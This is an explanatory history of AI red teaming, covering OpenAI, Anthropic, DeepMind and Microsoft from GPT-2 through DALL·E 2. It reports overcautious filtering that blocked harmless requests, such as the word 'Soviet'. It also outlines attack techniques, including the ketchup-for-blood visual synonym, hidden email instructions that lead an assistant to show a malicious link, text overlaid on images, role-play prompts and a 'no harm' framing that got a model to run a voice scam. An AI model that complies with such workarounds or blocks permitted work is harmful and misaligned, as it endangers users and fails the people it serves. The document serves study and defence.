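# How AI red teaming moved from in-house testing to outside experts

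## What red teaming means and who carries it out

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can find and reduce its faults. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or an image generator. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public or other AI models.

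In September 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, invited applications to its new Red Teaming Network. The company wrote that its red teaming had grown from "a focus on internal adversarial testing" to work with "a cohort of external experts", who helped to develop "domain specific taxonomies of risk" and evaluate possibly harmful capabilities in new systems (OpenAI, 2023). It gave the image generator DALL·E 2 (2022) and the language model GPT-4 (2023) as earlier examples of this work. This is OpenAI's own account, in a notice meant to attract applicants. Its accuracy depends on what the outside experts were able to do at each release, and the public record of that, which begins with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, is uneven.

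### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of AI practice by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reports that the US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" representing the United States. By the turn of the century, the military meaning had widened. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers as red teams alongside mock enemies, because all of them challenge the plans of the organisation that set them up.

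Members could come from inside or outside that organisation, but the Board cared more about independence and access. Its model was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The Board thought this programme had lasted partly because it had access to the details of what it was criticising, and partly because it reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme's own management. Elsewhere the Board found red teams that the bureaucracy had "captured" and others too remote from decisions to matter. It rated the department's overall record as mixed at best.

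Computer security kept the mock enemy from earlier red teaming and dropped most of the rest. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security in order to improve its defences. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, grew out of this tradition. It looked at first for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Within a year, the term was being used in government policy.

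The term "red teaming" became less precise when it moved from security to AI. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the AI meaning "fuzzier". In a security exercise, testers usually try to break into a particular target, and they either get in or they don't. Testers of a chatbot try to make it produce unwanted output, and somebody has to decide what is unwanted. Whether an answer about drug doses counts as a failure depends on a person's judgement about harm, made either before the test or on reading the answer.

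### Two definitions and a footnote

OpenAI took its definition of red teaming from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes. Its first author worked at OpenAI. The report defines a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often carried out by dedicated teams that try to think and act like attackers.

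The US government's definition of October 2023 follows that wording closely but adds to it. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which also told federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests, includes among the flaws "harmful or discriminatory outputs", behaviour that nobody foresaw or wanted, and risks from misuse of the system. A tester who gets customer records out of a chatbot has found a flaw under either definition, but the order also expressly covers a racist joke or useful advice on laundering money, even if nobody broke into anything and the software ran as built. Brundage and colleagues had discussed both accidents and misuse in the text around their definition, and the order put misuse in the definition itself. It also noted that testing often takes place "in collaboration with developers of AI", which fairly describes how most outside testers have worked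 since.

The policy database AGORA lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, but the wider meaning of red teaming is still in use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found the order's definition "strikingly vague" because it left open which risks such exercises can catch, who besides the developer should take part, and what should happen to the results.

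OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the report on risks, tests and safeguards that the company published with the model, quotes the 2020 definition but notes in two footnotes that OpenAI had used the term "somewhat differently than traditional usage in cybersecurity". The company applied "red teamer" to people doing stress testing and boundary testing (the search for unusual cases where a system goes wrong) as well as to those imitating attackers. It was working towards clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept the familiar one for simplicity and because its collaborators already used it. The number of red teamers in a system card is therefore a poor guide to how many of them attacked the model, since some may have spent their time asking it questions in their own field and marking the answers.

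### Benchmarks, audits and bounties

Red teaming overlaps with three other ways of checking an AI system. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which anyone can run on many models to compare the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is different because benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm". When a model gains an ability that no earlier model had, there may be no data set for the harm it could do, so a person has to look for that harm. Programs now do more of this searching, and according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. The two overlap when a developer saves a red team's successful prompts and tests every new model with them.

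An auditor checks whether an organisation's conduct complies with a law, a norm or its own stated principles, ideally with privileged access and no stake in the result. A red teamer looks for problems in a system that existing standards may not cover. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that people who mistake red teaming for an audit tend to share less about their weaknesses. OpenAI presented its red teaming network as a complement to third-party audits.

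Bug bounties, which pay people outside a company for each fault they report, were the main formal route that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 for unaffiliated people to take part. They described red teaming as a way for a company to apply its "internal resources" to risk. They also suggested a professional community of red teamers drawn from several organisations, and thought people who had not built a system might find it easier to think like its attackers. In 2023, OpenAI described an arrangement that falls between internal red teaming and bounties, in which the developer recruits outsiders to its own red team.

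None of these methods can show that a model is safe, and red teaming results are particularly easy to misread as proof that it is. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET notes, but testers who find nothing may only have looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon.

### Insiders, outsiders and programs

Internal testers work for the developer, and external testers come from outside it. Both kinds tested GPT-4. Microsoft, which planned to build the model into its Bing search engine, had more than 20 internal testers from law, policy, security, engineering and other departments probe the raw model. It later had more than 50 employees test the finished Bing Chat in weekly rounds. OpenAI, meanwhile, recruited outside specialists, including chemists, lawyers and security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, describes the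 two exercises in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023).

The example also shows that experts can be internal. Microsoft's lawyers were domain experts, people with professional or lived knowledge of a field who need not know AI, and Microsoft employed them. External testers are not necessarily independent in the Defense Science Board's sense, because the developer often selects and pays them. OpenAI also usually required members of its network to maintain confidentiality.

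*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI divides the work. Ahmad and colleagues value outsiders for knowledge the company lacks and for reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest", but prefer insiders where trade secrets or legal limits make outside testing impractical. They also write that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because staff see the early results first. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. This qualifies the 2023 statement, because although the experts helped to develop the taxonomies, they usually worked from a first draft by OpenAI's staff.

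Testing can also be manual, where a person writes the attacks, or automated, where a program does. In one manual test, Microsoft's testers laid written instructions over a picture and sent it to a model that accepts both images and text. The model often complied, though it usually refused the same kind of request when they typed it. In an automated test, Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, called Gopher, while a scoring program picked out the harmful replies. Automation produces more attacks, and Microsoft turned to it because its team had more products than it could test by hand. Many exercises combine the two methods, with people writing the first prompts and a model generating thousands of variations.

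### From a worry to a test question

The concern that a model could help criminals is too vague to test. A risk taxonomy, which is an organised list of the kinds of harm a system might cause, lets the developer classify the concern more narrowly, for example as fraud rather than weapons or hate speech. The category helps the developer decide whom to recruit and how to sort the findings, but it is still too broad for a tester to know what to type.

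A red team needs a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, to whom, and by what means. Ahmad and colleagues put this as a question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Microsoft's red team applied it to fraud, with a scammer as the actor and an ordinary person who could lose money or have their identity stolen as the victim. The means was a language model connected to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. The team tested whether a current model could be made to take on the scam and carry it through in natural speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that they got the model to accept the task with a prompt stating that no harm would follow, and they attribute the weakness to insufficient safety training. The work was a proof of concept and does not report how often real listeners would fall for the calls.

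A different threat model changes the test, even though the category is still fraud. In another of Microsoft's examples, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox. The assistant cannot reliably tell data from instructions, so it shows the user a malicious link. A team that had considered only criminals who use the model themselves would have missed this attack, as would a team that tested the model without the email program.

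Risks left off the list tend to go untested. The GPT-4 card sorts the model's risks under twelve headings, from hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) to economic impacts. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that any such list favours "some perspectives and framings" and that its categories overlap. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much the framing matters. The researchers reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, an instruction might name physical harm at the broadest level, loss of life at the middle level and one specific poison at the narrowest.

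They gave each of the 45 versions to the same attacking program and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often under the broadest and the narrowest instructions than under those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm, which suggests that a carefully defined taxonomy may not by itself make testing better. People may respond differently from programs to the same wording. But the study's broader conclusion, that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", applies to both, since testers mostly look for the risks their instructions describe.

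### What to ask of each exercise

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues ended their 2024 survey with questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Four similar questions are the most useful for judging how much authority passed to outsiders at each release.

- Who chose the risk categories? A chemist who works through a list that staff drew up has less influence than one who helps to write it. In Anthropic's 2023 tests for national-security risks, by the company's account to the Frontier Model Forum, outside specialists helped to define the threat models themselves and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability. Anthropic had already settled on national security as the subject.
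- What access did the testers have? Developers often hand over a snapshot, a saved version of the model from some point in its development, which may differ from the version they release. It may lack some or all of the mitigations, the measures that reduce risk, such as trained refusals and output filters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an early snapshot can reveal what a model is capable of before safeguards go on, but says little about the safety of the finished product. Tests after release show the product as users meet it, by which time the users have it too.
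- What did the developer change? At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. A finding can be correct and still lead to nothing, so the evidence to look for is a named fault followed by a named mitigation, and preferably a second test.
- Who decided what to publish? In the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined, only half had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and no common standard for reporting existed. Secrecy has a respectable history here. A military red team answers to its sponsor, and the Defense Science Board listed leaks to outsiders among the causes of failure. But the Pentagon was not offering its red teams to the public as a reason to trust a product.

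## Testing inside the laboratories, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company at first published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger models write more coherent text, and that this "staged release" let staff study each version before deciding about the next.

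### GPT-2 and its four partners

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier held people with few skills and little money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier held programmers capable of building a malicious product, such as a spam tool, and the top tier held well-funded, highly skilled groups, some working for governments. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and talked to security experts and policymakers. They found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone attempting it. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning.

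This was some evidence about the two lower tiers, whose plans are easier to observe, but much less about the top tier of governments and sophisticated criminals. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier was the most likely to have the means and the motive, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting it.

In-house researchers tested GPT-2 for bias by giving it the beginning of a sentence about, for example, a criminal, a police suspect or God. They collected at least 100 continuations of each, then read and sorted them. GPT-2 tended to make the criminal a man, most often described the suspect as white or black, and usually wrote about God in Christian terms. The two largest versions of the model did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion. The researchers had chosen these subjects largely because they came up often in earlier studies. They called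 their list "far from exhaustive" and said that the field had "no unbiased researchers" and no standard way to analyse bias.

While OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of GPT-2, it also gave four outside research groups either the model itself or a secure way to generate text from it. The University of Oregon worked on prompts that would reveal bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after further training of the model on a specialised subject.

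Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people would believe GPT-2's news stories. They had three versions of the model continue a *New York Times* article, chose the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, and asked people to rate their credibility. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles.

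Choosing the best outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script screened them. The difference in credibility between the two largest versions was smaller than that between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. These results mattered for the last stage of the release, because withholding the largest version did less to protect readers if they were nearly as likely to believe the one OpenAI had published in August.

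The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with GPT-2. Its researchers assembled four collections of extremist writing and trained a copy of the model further on each. They had no direct measure of ideology, so they examined each copy's most distinctive words and checked whether the outputs fell into separate topics along ideological lines. They concluded that the retrained copies could write "substantively consistent text". Because of the retraining, Grover, a model that other researchers had built to write and detect fake news, failed to detect most of the output. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be grounds for suspicion.

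Outside experts were working on an unreleased OpenAI model more than two years before the company assembled its panel for DALL·E 2, and five of them co-authored the 2019 report. OpenAI's standard agreement, which it published in summary, limited what these partners could do. They could use the model only for purposes listed in their own contracts and had to update the company on their research every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

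*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) described another problem with this kind of arrangement, which was that auditors might believe they would lose their early access if they shared unflattering outputs. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who got early access.

The partners had more influence on OpenAI's decision to publish than on the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues cite the partnerships as one reason they were confident in releasing the two largest versions. In November OpenAI published the full model with a description of its biases and a program that could recognise the model's writing with about 95% accuracy.

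### GPT-3 and its customers

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. From June 2020 it gave selected developers and researchers access through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its replies. This allowed OpenAI to review what customers wanted to build and limit how much they used the model, which it could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

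The paper that introduced GPT-3 included bias tests. According to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020), the model described women by their appearance more often than men, and its text about Black people consistently ranked low in sentiment, though it seemed less biased than earlier, smaller models. When Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, warned that GPT-3 could easily produce toxic language, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he shared the concern. He said the closed trial was partly meant to allow safety reviews before a full launch, and that a new toxicity filter was on by default.

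Outside scrutiny of GPT-3 came while customers were already using it. In September 2020 Fortune (2020) reported on a study by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, of offensive output from language models. The researchers had tested GPT-2 but believed that their findings applied to GPT-3. On 14 October OpenAI met academics from Stanford and other universities to discuss GPT-3. The meeting's summary, *Understanding the capabilities, limitations, and societal impact of large language models*, lists linguistics, philosophy, political science and cyber policy among their fields. These experts had come to discuss open research questions, four months after the first developers received access to the model.

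In 2021, a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether it made sense for scholars to be probing GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it commercially. Agarwal conceded that the timing was a problem, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). "So far, our strategy has been to have it happen in parallel," she said, adding that this should perhaps change for future models.

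OpenAI carried out preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and for Codex, its model for writing computer code. Ahmad and colleagues credit these assessments with laying the groundwork for external red teaming. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that staff at first viewed GPT-3 as an "internal research artifact" and so filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than they might have.

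The company also misjudged how people would misuse its models. It had built its usage rules and detection systems around misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, but it later stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

The mistaken threat model led to a weak safeguard. In earlier influence campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. Real users had exposed the error, which is an argument for releasing a model gradually, but also for consulting more widely before release, since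 forum moderators or medical fraud investigators might have put those misuses on the list.

### A hazard analysis for Codex

OpenAI made Codex, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, by training a GPT model further on public code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company assessed Codex. The team adapted hazard analysis, a method engineers use for systems whose failure could injure or kill people. Hazard analysis normally starts from a fair idea of what the system can do and how it fails. Nobody yet had that for Codex, so the team tested its abilities first.

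Codex handled programs with two or three interdependent variables well, but did poorly with four or more. It failed whenever several processes had to run at once without interfering with each other. It could write a single function or module but not plan a large system.

The team then looked for hazards from six kinds of source, which ranged from the model's applications to its legal, economic and environmental effects. It gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic, for example a death) to 4 (minor), and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined what the company should do. Two of the published examples show how this worked:

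- A hostile group might use Codex to help build a weapons system. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow and tightly specified tasks. A risk with this rating was acceptable if management reviewed it.
- Codex might write biased code, such as a program that assumes everyone is either male or female. The team rated this 2B, a level at which the company should "stop operations and rectify immediately". Usage rules, blocked outputs, better documentation and more careful selection of data would bring it down to 2C. At that level senior management had to decide whether to accept the risk.

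In the second example, red teaming is a way to verify that the safeguards work. It came at the end of a process in which the company's own staff had chosen the hazards and its managers would decide which ones to tolerate.

The ratings were less exact than they look. Khlaaf and colleagues say that numerical data on such new systems was not always available, so they used the ability tests to help estimate probabilities. Those tests took "significant effort by a human expert", who had to interpret and classify what Codex wrote. They recommend that people from safety, policy, security, engineering and law carry out such assessments together, and a large technology company already employs people in all of those fields.

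### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

A hazard analysis can rank risks, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed or whether one model resists them better than another. Those measurements take thousands of attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, another AI developer, collected 38,961 attempts from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. It hired 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

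Each worker wrote a short description of their plan, then held a conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". At every turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Anthropic supplied a few example topics but deliberately did not define "harmful", so the workers chose which risks to test.

The assistant came in three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and in four types. Workers did not know which version they were testing.

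- The plain model had a single sample conversation to show it the format, and no safety measure.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time. A second program, called a preference model, scored them for harm, and the worker saw only the two least harmful.
- For the fourth type, Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which meant training the assistant to write replies that the preference model would score highly.

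The preference model had learned what counted as harmful from the workers' choices between replies. Anthropic gathered 17,739 attacks, nearly half the total, on the largest prompted model for this purpose. Attacks on one version became training material for safer ones, so red teaming changed the product directly.

The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, although the researchers thought this was because the models tended to be evasive. The 14 sample conversations gave no clear protection, which surprised the researchers because the same measure had done well in their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. People who could adapt to the model's replies may have found weaknesses that the fixed set missed.

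The best-known result is that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. But this pattern appeared only in the harm scores that the preference model gave to the assistant's replies. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on those same scores, so the result is weaker than if the workers had noticed the difference too.

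About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which raised their piecework earnings but was a poor way to search for new faults. The researchers found that differences in workers' skill could not explain the main results.

Anthropic sorted the attacks into categories after collecting them. It drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers read each one. The reviewers could attach up to two of 20 labels, which the researchers had compiled from published lists of harms, the content rules of online platforms and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data. The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Many conversations were labelled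 "Other", which suggested to the researchers that no fixed list would be complete.

The reviewers also judged whether each attack had worked, and they often disagreed. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement". A success rate based on such ratings depends a good deal on who does the rating, even when the subject is an insult, which takes no special training to understand.

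Anthropic tried to filter personal information out of the attacks, then published them so that others could study them. The researchers listed several arguments against publishing, including the danger that someone would train a harmful model on the data and the bad press that nasty examples might bring. They had asked academics and people at three other companies for advice, but wrote that they had still decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

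### DeepMind's automated method

Some months earlier DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had used programs instead of crowdworkers to test a chatbot based on its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, divide the method into three steps:

1. A language model writes test questions. The team used Gopher for this as well, and simply asked it to continue a numbered "list of questions to ask someone".
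2. The chatbot answers each question.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimates whether the answer is offensive. The team made theirs by training a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations from an earlier project, in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots.

The first run produced half a million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. Many of the questions were innocent. One asked the chatbot about the most difficult thing it had to endure, and it complained about "stupid questions".

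Perez and colleagues then tried to make the questions more effective. They showed the question-writing model examples that had already worked, trained it further on such examples, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for every offensive answer it drew out. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive answers to more than 40% in the most aggressive version. It also made the questions repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" This version would have looked the best by success rate alone, even though it repeatedly exploited one weakness.

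People and programs found different faults. Of the 100 phrases the researchers listed as most likely to signal an offensive answer, 37 did not occur in the earlier project's human-written data. The paid workers in that project relied more on rude questions, and about 36% of their questions were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% in the first automated run.

The team could look for other harms by changing the prompt or the check on the answers. To find leaks of training data, it searched the half-million answers for 13-word runs that also appeared in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 cases. It then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 answers, and 479 distinct numbers also appeared in the training data. Around 200 of these belonged to helplines, including suicide and poison-control lines, and the chatbot sometimes gave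 them out in the wrong context. Only someone with access to the training data could have run these comparisons, which is an advantage of testing inside the laboratory.

Some of the findings suggested specific repairs. The chatbot often told a joke about dyslexic people, and the team traced it to the training data, where it occurred 546 times. Developers could delete such material before training the next model, or block particular phrases. The team proposed these repairs but did not report testing a repaired chatbot.

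Automated attacks have since become a standard part of red teaming, but researchers still disagree about how to score the answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. It also gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated judges. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, and two of the judges disagreed about which of two models was easier to attack.

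### Answers that need a specialist

Crowdworkers and classifiers could recognise an insult but could not reliably tell whether a technical answer was dangerous. Some of Anthropic's workers had asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a usable recipe from nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to evaluate such answers "without sufficient knowledge about weapons and chemistry". They suggested, among other remedies, asking outside organisations with expertise in these fields to test the models. They contrasted their own workers, whose expertise they did not know, with the specialists OpenAI had selected by field to test DALL·E 2.

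The lack of specialists probably affected the attacks as well as the ratings. Anthropic's models had learned partly from computer code, yet the researchers saw no request for a malicious program among the 38,961 attacks. They thought a group with more domain experts might have tried this. Anthropic's own staff had succeeded by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, a trick missing from the workers' attacks.

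DeepMind's classifier could detect a narrower range of harms than the crowdworkers could, because it had been trained only to recognise offensive conversation. It might have classed a polite, accurate explanation of how to make a poison as harmless. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier for hate speech "will not detect misinformation", and that a flawed one could miss whole types of failure. They recommended using automated testing alongside manual testing, and having people check what a classifier flagged when its accuracy was in doubt.

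People can check only what they know. Wan and colleagues encountered this limit in 2026, when one of them labelled the 1,040 answers by hand to provide a human standard for the automated judges. They note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

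## DALL·E 2 and the first outside panel, 2022

OpenAI dates its external red teaming to DALL·E 2, which it previewed in April 2022. The model could draw a picture from a written description and make variations on an existing picture. It could also replace part of a photograph while keeping the shadows and textures consistent, which is called inpainting. Ahmad and colleagues cite inpainting as an example of a new feature that makes outside testers particularly useful.

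### The 23 outsiders

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws and vulnerabilities in DALL·E 2. Vox reported that one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, which OpenAI did. About 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists had access in the first weeks of the preview. They could not use the pictures commercially, whereas the first companies to receive GPT-3 could build products on it.

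OpenAI might have limited the release without this advice, since it had already released GPT-2 in stages and GPT-3 through a closed trial. But this is one of the few decisions about DALL·E 2 with a public record of outsiders recommending a step that the company then took.

The panel tested a version of DALL·E 2 that already had some safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues write that panel members got past "existing defenses" against sexually explicit pictures.

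### Six kinds of risk

OpenAI published its findings in *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations* (Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). The document's opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, call it a summary of "initial findings" on risks and on the measures against them. Fawzi, in *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article written just after the announcement, lists its six categories:

- **Explicit content.** The model could still produce pictures that suggested violence or nudity, even though OpenAI blocked direct requests for them.
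- **Bias and representation.** It drew too many white people, made nurses mostly women and chief executives mostly men, and gave weddings, restaurants and homes a Western look by default.
- **Harassment, bullying and exploitation.** Anyone could alter a photograph of a real person convincingly, with far less time and skill than Photoshop requires.
- **Disinformation.** The same realism would help people who wanted to fake an event.
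- **Economic effects.** The model might take work from designers, photographers, models and artists.
- **Copyright and trademarks.** It could draw protected logos and characters.

It is hard to tell how much of this list came from the panel. In later red teaming, OpenAI's staff made the first choice of areas to test. If they already did so for DALL·E 2, they drafted the categories. The sources of individual findings are slightly clearer. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teamers with discovering visual synonyms, harmless words that produce pictures resembling forbidden content. OpenAI's staff found, by comparing models they had trained themselves, that filtering the training data had reduced the number of women in the model's pictures.

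### Ketchup for blood

OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data and put a filter on prompts, the descriptions that users type. A visual synonym gets around both measures. Fawzi's example works like this:

1. A user asks for a man with blood all over his shirt. The filter treats the request as violent, and no picture appears.
2. The user asks for a man with ketchup all over his shirt. The wording is harmless, so the filter lets it through.
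3. The model draws red liquid on a shirt, and most people who see the picture take it for blood.

*Risks and Limitations* gives a nastier example, in which a horse asleep in a pool of ketchup looks like a mutilated animal. Removing violent pictures from the training data does not prevent this. Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP* points out that the model can combine what it has learned about ketchup and sleeping horses without ever having been trained on a picture of a dead horse.

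OpenAI distinguished visual synonyms, which a user chooses on purpose, from "spurious content", an explicit picture that the user did not ask for, such as one of real guns when the request was for toys. The distinction is harder to apply to the document's other pair of examples, "A person eating an eggplant" and "A person putting a whole eggplant into her mouth". OpenAI admitted that the line was "hard to draw and highly contextual". It still needed the distinction because it suspended users who broke its rules, and two people could get similar pictures with very different intentions.

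Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI strengthened its defences against visual synonyms before deploying the system. Later evidence suggests that this worked fairly well against the worst material. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew severely criticise the release in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, but they knew of no clear case of anyone using DALL·E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures. They had seen Reddit users report trying prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", failing, and often losing their accounts.

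Suggestive pictures were easier to get. The Cybernetic Forests article reported that the filter refused a request for people kissing with tongues, but that adding frog tongues and eggs to the prompt produced results that were "decidedly not G-rated". The article included only one of the tamer pictures, to avoid a ban, and argued that researchers and artists needed some way to look for such faults without risking their accounts. OpenAI had invited the 23 members of its panel to look for them, but other people who tried could lose access.

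The strict rules also affected users who meant no harm. According to Cybernetic Forests, the filter at one point blocked prompts containing the word "Soviet" as too political, and it allowed pictures of men kissing men but not of women kissing women. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) uses the author's own experience of the system in July 2022 as a case study and calls its moderation "exhaustively punitive". One person's experience cannot show how often the filter was wrong, but tests that count only harmful pictures would miss harmless requests that were blocked.

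A more direct defence against visual synonyms is to check the finished picture as well as the prompt. Casper and colleagues list such a filter among OpenAI's measures for DALL·E 2, and the company has kept using one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes separate checks on the request, on any picture the user uploads and on the result before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's next image model builds on the same approach.

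### How a filter removed women

The filter on the training data caused a different problem. In its account of how it prepared the data, OpenAI says staff described the images they wanted to exclude and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples for each category. They used these to train classifiers, which they improved by having people label difficult cases. They set the classifiers to catch nearly everything violent or sexual, even if that meant discarding many harmless images, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

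To see what the filters had done, staff trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as they had hoped. But given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost nothing but men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers themselves might also be biased. Staff then counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

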